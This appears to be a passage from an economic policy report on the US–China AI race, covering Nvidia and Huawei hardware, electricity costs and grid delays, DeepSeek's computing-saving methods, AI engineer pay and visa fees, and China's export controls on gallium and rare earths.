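The case against the sales is that they would give China much more powerful chips. An H200 has roughly six times the performance of the H20, the best chip that Nvidia could previously sell there, and Tom's Hardware compares a cluster of 10,000 H200s to those that trained models of the GPT-4 generation. American laboratories now use more than 100,000 chips at once, but 10,000 more would matter to a company like DeepSeek. At a congressional hearing in January, expert witnesses played down fears that China was about to overtake America in AI, but all warned about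 wider access to advanced chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

The evidence supports a charge well above 25 per cent, or no sales at all, as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes. A low H200 price would do more to slow Huawei if its capacity outgrew demand, because each H200 sold would then replace a Huawei chip. Liang reportedly expected the chip shortage to last about three years, which would mean Huawei's capacity outgrows demand around 2029.

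## Huawei's chip clusters and cheap Chinese electricity

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by joining hundreds or thousands of them into systems that can work on one AI model together, and its customers accept bigger electricity bills. In Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026), Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, says that building such systems is the only way China can overcome the limits of its chip manufacturing. Since electricity is cheap in parts of China, Huawei appears to be substituting a cheap input for an expensive one.

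### How a cluster works

A large AI model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers spread it over many chips. Each chip does part of the calculation and passes its results to others, and a chip waiting for data does no useful work. Adding chips therefore helps only if the links between them are fast enough.

Nvidia's fastest links are short copper cables that join the 72 chips in each of its current racks. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, even when all of them are sending at once. Outside the rack, the speed drops to 100 gigabytes a second per chip, so software has to keep the busiest traffic inside.

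According to Epoch AI (2026), Huawei instead uses optical links to extend its fast network across many cabinets. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connected 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 cabinets. The newer Atlas 950 has 64 chips in each cabinet and 16 cabinets in each pod, or 1,024 chips per pod. In the largest announced version, another layer of switches connects eight pods. At that size, Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested.

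This design suits mixture-of-experts models better than some others. These models consist of many parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. With more chips, each chip can hold fewer experts, so its weakness matters less. The chips then exchange many tiny messages, and fast delivery matters more than the capacity of each link. Huawei has not published the communication speeds between distant chips that outsiders would need to judge how well its largest systems work.

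Large networks also use power, and their parts fail. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) counts 14 optical transceivers per chip, or more than 5,000 in total. If each one failed on average once in a million hours (an invented figure), the system would lose one about every eight days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, the CloudMatrix used four times as much power as Nvidia's rack at the time. It had only about 1.6 times the computing power, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's delivered 2.6 times as much computing per watt.

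Chinese customers bought systems built from Huawei's 910C chip anyway. Huawei said in September that more than 1,000 were in use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

### Huawei's cabinet and Nvidia's racks

The next table compares one Atlas 950 cabinet with Nvidia's GB300 rack and its successor, the Vera Rubin. The GB300's computing speed, memory speed and power use come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, and the Vera Rubin's power use comes from Hashrate Index. The other specifications come from Huawei and Nvidia's product pages. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. 8-bit arithmetic is a fast, low-precision kind that AI developers often use.

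| | Huawei Atlas 950 cabinet | Nvidia GB300 rack | Nvidia Vera Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| 8-bit computing, petaflops | 59 | 360 | 1,260 |
| 16-bit computing, petaflops | 31 | 180 | 288 |
| Memory, terabytes | 6.1 | 20 | 20.7 |
| Memory speed, terabytes a second | 256 | 576 | 1,400 |
| Power, kilowatts | about 100 | about 153 | 190–230 |
| 8-bit petaflops per kilowatt | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.5–6.6 |
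| Assumed price per chip | $20,000 | $40,000 | not available |

The prices are Epoch AI's assumptions, since the Huawei chip has no authoritative price. The gap in power use is probably wider than the table shows, because the GB300's figure includes a share of the cooling, while Huawei's excludes the separate cabinets that hold network equipment. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* reports that the largest version has 32 of these network cabinets for every 128 cabinets of chips.

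A pod of 1,024 Huawei chips has less 8-bit computing power than a single Vera Rubin rack and uses seven or eight times as much electricity. But the pod has nearly five times as much memory and almost three times the memory speed. Huawei's clusters therefore compare best on tasks limited by memory, such as running trained models for users.

Clustering makes up for weak chips by using more of them, so it does not relieve a shortage of chips. Using more electricity can help with the shortage if chips are built with smaller processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating). Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, so a factory gets more working ones from the same silicon, but the resulting chip does less work for the power it draws. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950's two processor dies are about 40 per cent smaller than the 910C's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026)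 puts a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent today, and the estimates for a building planned for Ascend 950 chips imply about 3.6 kilowatts.

### What cheap electricity is worth

The cost of a unit of computing is

$$C = k + p\,e$$

where $k$ is the cost of the hardware, $p$ is the price of electricity and $e$ is the energy used. Let side A run Nvidia's systems and side B run Huawei's. Their costs are equal when

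$$k_B = k_A + p_A e_A - p_B e_B$$

So B can afford more expensive hardware only if it spends less on electricity than A for the same amount of computing. Even if B's electricity were free, its hardware could cost at most $p_A e_A$ more, which is what A spends on electricity for that computing.

That limit is low. SemiAnalysis estimates that a large company pays $2.31 an hour to own and run a GB300 chip, which draws 2.12 kilowatts including its share of other equipment. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a recent estimate for American data centres, electricity accounts for 16 cents of the $2.31. Even with free electricity, B could pay only 7 per cent more than A for hardware and still match A's total cost.

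Tom's Hardware gives an electricity price of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in some regions of China in 2025, compared with a national average of about 9 cents in 2022. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. If the full discount applied to the 5.6-cent price, it would fall to 2.8 cents.

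An Atlas 950 cabinet uses four times as much electricity as a GB300 rack for the same 8-bit computing. The next table shows B's electricity bill for matching the computing of one GB300 chip, and what B's hardware would have to cost for the two sides to break even.

| B's electricity price per kilowatt-hour | B's electricity bill per hour | Break-even cost of B's hardware, compared with A's |
|---|---|---|
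| 7.5 cents (A's price) | $0.64 | 22% lower |
| 5.6 cents | $0.48 | 15% lower |
| 2.8 cents | $0.24 | 4% lower |
| free | $0 | 7% higher |

Even with the full subsidy, B spends more on electricity than A, so its hardware would have to be slightly cheaper than Nvidia's to match A's total cost. Older Huawei chips come closer to breaking even. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes a site near Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, that uses about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Horinger uses 2.5 times as much, but if it paid 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour and the Memphis site paid 7.5 cents, its electricity bill per unit of computing would be 8 per cent lower. That saving would offset only a tiny difference in chip prices.

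The actual difference in chip prices seems to be much larger. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's chip costs about 2.7 times as much as Nvidia's for the same 8-bit computing. Epoch AI's cost estimates for Horinger and Colossus 2 don't help to check this. Both come to about $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch AI calculated them from the power supply rather than from what each owner paid for chips.

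If B's hardware costs 2.7 times as much as A's, cutting B's electricity price from 7.5 to 2.8 cents lowers its cost of computing by about 6 per cent. With an influence weight of ½ on computing, B's odds rise by only 3 per cent.

Cheap electricity matters more when memory speed limits the work. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but Huawei's system uses about 1.5 times as much electricity to deliver the same speed. B's total cost is then lower if it pays less than about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which the subsidy would make possible. The comparison for computing power was similar in 2022. Huawei's 910B had about a third of the H100's performance at about a third of its price, according to Epoch AI, and used about 1.5 times as much energy per calculation.

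For most other work, Chinese laboratories have reason to buy Huawei's clusters because they can't get Nvidia's chips at American prices. At the Chinese B300 prices of late November, Huawei's computing costs about the same as Nvidia's or less. The extra electricity adds roughly 36 cents an hour at 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 48 cents at the American price, while the equivalent Nvidia hardware would cost more than $5 an hour in China. A Chinese laboratory would probably choose Huawei even at American electricity prices. The clusters make sense mainly because of export controls, and cheap power only reduces the added expense of running them.

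### The cost of waiting for power

A data centre needs a connection as well as a tariff, and the two can differ greatly in value. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over 12 years. They took account of construction, chips, electricity, taxes, revenue and the time needed to start operating. An American site is worth roughly $10 billion over its lifetime in their model, and these changes reduce its value:

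| Change at an American site | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Electricity price 25% higher | $110 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| Electricity price doubled | $441 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million |

Electricity matters so little because it costs less than 5 per cent of the site's annual revenue in the main scenario. A delay postpones all the revenue, nearly $200 million a month once the site is fully running. It also leaves an AI developer with less computing power for its next model.

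Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private. Their estimated cost of delay also jumps, for no obvious reason, from $190 million for the second six months to $334 million for the third. Their finding that a year's delay costs more than a doubling of the electricity price is probably more reliable than the exact amounts.

The model covers ten countries but not China, though it can still be used to estimate roughly how long a delay cheaper electricity would offset. An American site that paid 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 7.5 would gain about $110 million, the cost of a two-month delay. A price of 2.8 cents would offset a delay of nearly five months, and free electricity one of about nine. A country with quick grid connections can therefore be a better place to build than one with cheaper power and a long wait to connect.

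### Why a queue works like a high price

A grid queue rations electricity, so the virtual price of power is higher than the tariff. In the Carnegie model, a company would do as well to start at once and pay 16.7 cents for electricity over the life of the site as to wait a year and pay 7.5 cents.

The virtual price of electricity is far higher for a company that already has its chips. A full 100-megawatt site earns about $2.70 for every kilowatt-hour it uses, so a company with chips sitting in a warehouse would gain from buying power at almost any price below $2.70 per kilowatt-hour minus its other running costs.

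Companies can avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this can save a year or more, although the electricity usually costs more than grid power. The developer of Colossus 2 put its turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get approval sooner. On-site turbines limit the harm from a queue, but only while turbines are available. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold out through 2028, and large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive.

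The available evidence doesn't show that China's abundant power lets it open data centres sooner than the United States. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building started operating 20 months later, in June 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's buildings have taken about two years on average from the start of the outer shell to operation. The Carnegie estimate for the United States is also about two years, counted from final approval, and OpenAI powered up the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. These figures are counted from different starting points, and a shortage of chips may have delayed Horinger more than power did. Huawei now offers a service that it hopes will deliver AI data centres in four to six months.

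### Will power limit the United States?

This argument rests on how slowly the American grid grows. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in 2024 new power plants of more than 20 megawatts faced a median wait of 30 months for approval of their connection requests and another 35 months to begin operating. New data centres in northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a connection, and large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive. The United States built about 700 miles of new transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year in the previous five years. China now generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and has added more than 20 times as much generation as the United States since 2005.

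American demand for electricity is growing quickly too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026. If each used as much power as a GB300 and all were installed in America, they would need about 12.5 gigawatts, the output of a dozen typical nuclear plants. Many will go to other countries, but connecting a new power plant to the American grid takes five years, so adding even half that much supply every year could be difficult.

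American companies, however, have so far found power for very large sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the three largest in operation, all in the United States, at 1,037, 946 and 824 megawatts. Horinger has 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei chips at 221 megawatts, but projects 700 by the third quarter of 2027. The Carnegie model ranks the United States second of ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, though one more year of delay would drop it to fifth.

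AI companies can also outbid most other users for electricity, because it is such a small part of their costs. And the forecasts of demand may be wrong. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in early 2025, listed the need for a massive surge in power supply among the "loaded assumptions" of American AI policy. The gigawatt site now running is some evidence that this assumption has been sound so far.

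The United States can also get round the limit by using better chips, its cheap input, to save on power. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Vera Rubin chips, with 700,000 petaflops of 8-bit computing. Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinets would provide about 59,000 petaflops from the same power. An American company that can't get a new connection can replace the old chips at a site that already has one. By the figures in the first table, replacing GB300 racks with Vera Rubin racks would raise 8-bit computing by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 without using more electricity.

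Slow grid connections therefore seem more likely to raise American costs and delay particular sites than to stop American computing from growing in the next year or two. The danger would grow if companies had replaced their old chips, turbines had sold out, and chip supply still kept outpacing new connections. An extra chip would then add computing capacity only if it replaced an older one, and access to electricity would determine how much computing each side had.

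China is a long way from that point. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, including older models. If they used as much power per chip as an Atlas 950 cabinet, they would need about 2.3 gigawatts in total, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the electricity China generates. China would need many more chips before building more power plants let it run more AI.

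## DeepSeek and the use of engineers in place of chips

Chinese laboratories can also make up for weak or scarce chips by designing AI models that need less computing. The best-known example is DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024, which performed about as well as leading American models. DeepSeek said training it cost $5.576 million, and many commentators concluded that export controls had pushed China to use engineering skill in place of chips.

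The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This excludes salaries and the cost of earlier research and experiments. V3 is good evidence that DeepSeek could train a strong model with little computing, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek spent a larger share of its budget on engineers than American laboratories did.

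### How DeepSeek saved computing

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts its training at 250 billion calculations per token. Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters uses all of them for every token and needs 2,448 billion calculations, nearly ten times as many.

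Another method saves memory. As a model writes an answer, it keeps a record of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. V3 compresses this record to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama. For a document of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, and an H800 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. This helps mostly when the model is serving users, because one chip can then handle more of them.

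DeepSeek also did most of V3's training calculations with 8 bits per number instead of the usual 16, which in theory doubles their speed. Rounding errors can build up at this lower precision, so DeepSeek's engineers gave each small group of numbers its own scale, moved running totals into a more precise format at short intervals, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. When they tested the method on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit version's.

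DeepSeek's most direct response to export controls was to work around the slow communication between H800 chips, which Nvidia had reduced to comply with the controls. In V3's training, exchanging data took about as long as calculating, so chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek wrote software that did both at once, which removed almost all of the waiting.

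### V4 and the move to Huawei's chips

DeepSeek has since used its savings to train larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, trained on 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token. By that rule, V4 needed about three times as much computing as V3, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

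V4's largest reported savings are in processing long texts. Some of its layers merge every four tokens into one entry and use only the 1,024 most relevant entries. Others merge every 128 tokens, which reduces a million-token text to about 7,800 entries. At that length, V4 uses 27 per cent of the computing that its predecessor, V3.2, needs for each new token, and 10 per cent of the memory V3.2 needs to store its record of the text.

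DeepSeek is now trying to do without Nvidia for training as well. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team had post-trained V4 on about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, notes that Huawei led the work, not DeepSeek. Post-training refines a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. It is much easier than training a model from the beginning, and accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the chip hours used to train V3. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported at the time that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

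Reports disagree on when DeepSeek would start training its next model, V5. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) described the training as planned in early November, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, dated it to 2027. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal*, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times, said DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Huawei's chips. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek has begun with trial runs.

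The preparation has taken a lot of engineering. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports that the two companies tuned DeepSeek's software for a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips. They used TileLang, a programming language that also works with Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips, which makes switching brands cheaper.

Even so, engineers have not fully made up for the missing chips. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the *Wall Street Journal* that their research had repeatedly slowed in the past year, partly because they were short of computing power. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, to move chips from serving customers to training.

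### What an engineer costs

A Chinese laboratory has a stronger reason to rely on engineers if it can also hire them cheaply. World Journal's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才* compares the financial accounts of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, with the salaries OpenAI advertises. Ginger River Review's *What China’s AI Talent Market Is Paying For* gives a Chinese recruiter's impression of the wider market. 최's *보수 상한철폐" 中 빅테크, AI 인재 확보 사활 평균 월급 2500만 원* gives average pay for senior AI staff in China.

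| Group | Annual pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most AI staff in China, cash only | $45,000–74,000 | Ginger River Review |
| Average MiniMax employee, 2025 | about $203,000 | World Journal |
| Average AI scientist or team leader in China, early 2026 | about $235,000 | 최 |
| Best-paid new PhDs in China, including shares | about $445,000 | Ginger River Review |
| OpenAI base salaries, before shares | $250,000–445,000 | World Journal |

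Ordinary AI engineers seem to be much cheaper in China, but the gap narrows for senior staff and may reverse for the most sought-after researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Chinese companies now compete for the same people. A person familiar with Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, told reporters that it tries to offer 50 per cent more to researchers who have offers from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to media reports, ByteDance pays one former DeepSeek researcher 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year. *В Китае усилилась конкуренция за специалистов в сфере ИИ* (Воробьева, 2026) reports that an executive denied the figure.

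In late November, a server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost 2.5 to 3.9 times as much on China's black market as in America. At those prices, China could pay 50 per cent more than America for top researchers and still have a comparative advantage in them, because they would be cheaper relative to chips than in America. At the rents from before November, when computing cost about the same in both countries, paying that much more for researchers would have given China a comparative advantage in chips instead.

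### Pay and skill

The contest models use the cost of a given amount of research skill, which cannot be worked out from pay alone. A researcher on $1 million a year is cheaper per unit of skill than one on $250,000 if she gets more than four times as much done. Company averages make this harder to judge because they include sales and office staff. Offers that include shares are also hard to compare, since the shares may end up worth far more or less than expected.

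A researcher's output also depends on the chips available. Under the multiplicative formula with equal weights, a laboratory with four times as many chips per engineer gains twice as much research effort from hiring another engineer. With more chips per engineer, an American laboratory can therefore afford to pay more for the same person. High American pay is partly a result of plentiful chips and need not mean that American engineers are better.

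Export controls on chips may even make engineers more expensive for China. Recruitment experts cited by 최 say that the best researchers care more about access to computing than about salary. If so, a laboratory short of chips has to offer more money to attract them. The models in this report omit this effect because they hold the price of engineers fixed when there is a wedge on chips.

Higher offers have not yet reversed the flow of people. According to research by Carnegie China cited in World Journal, 2,145 more AI researchers moved to the United States in 2025 than left it, while China had a net loss of 1,729. Many people reportedly prefer to stay in America because they can work on the most advanced models there or want a better work-life balance.

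### The cost of an American visa

The United States has also tried to make some foreign engineers more expensive for its own companies to hire. American employers use the H-1B visa to hire skilled workers from abroad, and usually pay $2,000 to $5,000 in fees. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 payment for new visas. The payment generally did not apply to renewals or to people already in America on student visas, according to Gulf News' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*.

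Employers do not currently have to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee. A federal court in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, and a court in California blocked it separately on 30 September. *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty* (Davies and Mochernak, 2026) reports that it was still blocked at the end of November. But Trump has extended his order imposing the fee until September 2027, and National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* warns that the government intends to collect the fee if the courts allow it. The government has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265, which would cover many foreign graduates already in the country.

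A $100,000 visa fee adds little to what a leading AI laboratory pays for an engineer. Spread over a three-year visa, it adds about 3 per cent to the cost of a researcher who earns $1 million a year, or 7 per cent for one who earns $445,000. If engineers have an influence weight of ½, the fee would lower the American side's odds by about 2 to 4 per cent even if every engineer needed a new visa.

The $100,000 H-1B fee matters much more for jobs with ordinary salaries. The White House says visa requests from workers abroad fell by nearly 97 per cent after the order, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*. For most employers the fee worked almost like a ban, though some probably hired exempt students instead. AI start-ups and universities that can't match OpenAI's pay could lose people they would otherwise have hired.

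### How much computing a new idea needs

A country with many engineers and few chips is better off if its engineers can find new methods without much computing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations that Meta used in its Llama 3 models or DeepSeek used in V3. For each, he estimated how much computing the original researchers' experiments used in total and how fast their hardware was.

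Some important ideas needed very little computing. The researchers who invented the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, trained each of their models on a single machine with eight chips. Together those chips were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A quarter of the innovations used almost no computing in total, because they made the same calculations more efficient and did not require training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once for a short test. ZeRO, for example, a method of spreading a model's training over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

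Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more total computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow rival countries in discovering better algorithms, because they probably already have enough chips to do so.

His figures leave out failed experiments, and including them could change the result a lot. If only one idea in twenty works and each needs eight chips, testing all twenty at once takes 160 chips. Many innovations also need further tests on large models before a company will risk an expensive training run on them. The figures also omit post-training methods and secret innovations at companies such as OpenAI and Google. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips could run smaller experiments and abandon bad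 ideas sooner, so a limit on chips might do less harm than the figures suggest.

Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the amount required also grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that the typical innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s by 2028. That is still a small number for a large Chinese laboratory, but it could be too many for a university.

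This study counts each innovation equally, although some save far more computing than others. It also doesn't measure how many more innovations a laboratory would find if it hired more engineers, so it can't determine σ, the elasticity of substitution between chips and engineers.

### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

Chan (2026), a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese laboratories pursue efficiency "largely out of necessity". The economist John Hicks had already suggested in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, people look harder for inventions that save it.

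In the contest model, expensive chips give side B a stronger reason than side A to look for methods that save computing only if σ is below 1. Suppose chips cost B three times as much as A, engineers cost both the same, and a new method cuts the computing that any task needs by 10 per cent. If chips and engineers are needed in fixed proportions, the method raises B's odds by 8 per cent. If σ is 1, it raises them by 5 per cent, and if σ is 2.58, by only 2 per cent, because B then spends little on chips. The same method would raise A's odds by 5 or 6 per cent in all three cases.

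American laboratories also have good reason to save computing, because they spend so much on it. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, the tenfold difference between V3 and Llama equals about two years of ordinary progress, although DeepSeek released V3 only five months after Meta released Llama. But Meta had deliberately chosen an older, simpler design, so the comparison with Llama makes V3 look more exceptional than it was. Google researchers had published work on mixture-of-experts models years before. Chan adds that American laboratories and chipmakers are also moving to 4-bit numbers.

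DeepSeek also built on other people's methods. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3, DeepSeek developed only five. V4 uses Muon, a training method that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, and a refinement of the model's attention system that DeepSeek credits partly to OpenAI. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change companies. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì* reports that Wu Yonghui, a Google DeepMind vice-president who had worked on Gemini, joined ByteDance in February 2025 and took over Seed. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and joined Tencent that December.

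American laboratories can also learn from DeepSeek, which publishes most of its methods. If A adopts a method that B discovered, both sides need less computing and, under the multiplicative formula, the odds return to what they were before the discovery. DeepSeek's discoveries therefore help China in the race only while American laboratories can't use them or are slow to adopt them.

A shortage of chips is also hard to separate from a shortage of money. Zhao and colleagues describe the huge cost of large chip clusters as a barrier for small companies in general, and mention the French start-up Mistral as another company in DeepSeek's position. A laboratory with little money would want to save computing even at American prices. And since all Chinese laboratories faced the same controls, the controls can't explain why DeepSeek was better at saving computing than many of its Chinese rivals.

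Efficiency is only one reason Chinese models are good. Chinese laboratories also had smuggled and rented chips, and some trained their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Chan lists all these reasons but does not estimate how much each contributed.

The strongest evidence that chip scarcity drove DeepSeek's methods is its software for hiding the delays from the H800's slow connections, a problem that American rules had made worse. The evidence suggests that scarcity made the other efficiency methods more urgent, but that Chinese laboratories would probably have adopted many of them anyway.

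### Looking for specialisation in the budgets

Measured by spending, China would be specialising in engineers if its laboratories spent a larger share of their research budgets on them than American laboratories do. Checking this would require figures for each laboratory's spending on research staff and on computing for research, at the prices it actually paid. Neither low training costs nor a large number of engineers is enough to show it.

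A hundred researchers on MiniMax's average pay would cost about $20 million a year, more than three times the famous figure for DeepSeek V3's final training run. This doesn't show that DeepSeek spends mainly on people, because the comparison leaves out the chips DeepSeek used for experiments and for serving customers, which may have cost far more than the final run.

MiniMax's staff cost $84.3 million in 2025. Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to an estimate mentioned earlier. If MiniMax's spending followed the same split, it would have spent about $170 million on computing. A much lower figure would suggest that it specialises in engineers, and a much higher one would suggest the opposite. This test is rough because the $84.3 million covers all the company's employees, not just researchers.

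Large Chinese companies do not seem to be moving their money out of computing. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. One year of that spending would cover about 87,000 people at MiniMax's average pay. Much of the investment will go to serving customers rather than to research, so we can't infer the research budget from it, but the plan is hard to reconcile with a strategy of relying on cheap engineers.

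American companies spend much more in total. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. But these totals do not show how each side divides its budget.

These figures therefore neither confirm nor rule out specialisation in spending. Even if Chinese laboratories did spend a larger share on engineers, it might be only because they can't buy all the chips they want.

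### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek estimates that V4 is three to six months behind on reasoning tests, where the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In April, Chan put the gap for Chinese models in general at "several months or more". Both estimates predate the restrictions of November 2026, and the slower research that Chinese engineers describe could have widened the gap since.

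The lag depends on the task. V4 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests of very long texts but worse on tests of general knowledge. It was slightly behind the best American models on tests of multi-step work, such as programming. Test scores also don't always reflect differences in reliability that matter to users.

A gap of a few months looks small next to the difference in computing. If algorithms alone make AI three times as efficient each year, a laboratory whose methods are three to six months old needs 1.3 to 1.7 times as much computing for the same result. America's advantage in chips is much larger, which could mean that Chinese engineers make up for many of the missing chips.

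But following is also cheaper than leading. A laboratory six months behind can read its rivals' papers, hire their staff and skip experiments that others have shown to be useless. If it took the lead, it would lose much of that help and need more chips to stay ahead.

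## China's controls on gallium and rare earths

China can raise its rival's costs too. It produces almost all of the world's gallium and refines most of the world's rare earths. It has restricted exports of gallium since 2023 and of some rare earths since April 2025. In mid-November 2026, yttrium oxide, a rare-earth compound, cost about 185 times as much in North America as in China. American chip controls have never caused a price gap nearly that large, but they probably do much more harm, because AI companies spend a great deal on chips and hardly anything on yttrium.

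### What the metals do

Manufacturers make AI processors from silicon, but the equipment around them needs rarer metals. Data centres use gallium compounds in their power electronics and in the lasers that send data through optical fibre. Germanium reduces signal loss in the fibre. Neodymium magnets turn the motors in disk drives and cooling fans, and small amounts of dysprosium and terbium keep such magnets working at high temperatures.

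Yttrium protects the machines that make chips. An etching machine carves circuits with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also erodes the machine's own parts. As 王 (2026) explains in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, particles from the damaged parts can fall on the chips and ruin them, so toolmakers coat the parts with yttrium oxide. Yttrium also shields gas turbine blades from heat, so a shortage could delay the turbines that American data centres buy when they can't wait for a grid connection.

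China makes 99 per cent of the world's newly extracted gallium (Schnebele, *Gallium*, US Geological Survey (USGS), 2026) and accounts for 69 per cent of its germanium (Kitco, *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs*, 2026). It also refines 91 per cent of rare earths (Keen and Georges, *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026*, 2026) and makes 94 per cent of permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Many other countries have the ores, but few have plants that can separate and purify the metals.

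### Restrictions and pauses

| Date | Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Exporters need a licence for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027, except for military buyers |
| April 2025 | Exporters need a licence for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium | In force |
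| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

Many observers took the December 2024 ban as retaliation for tighter American chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The October 2025 rules went further by covering foreign magnets with even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. The Independent's *To hit back at the United States in their trade war* notes that China borrowed this idea from America's foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some goods made abroad.

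At the end of October 2025 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. China paused its newest rules and the ban on sales to America. In return, Washington delayed a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). China's pauses were due to end in November 2026.

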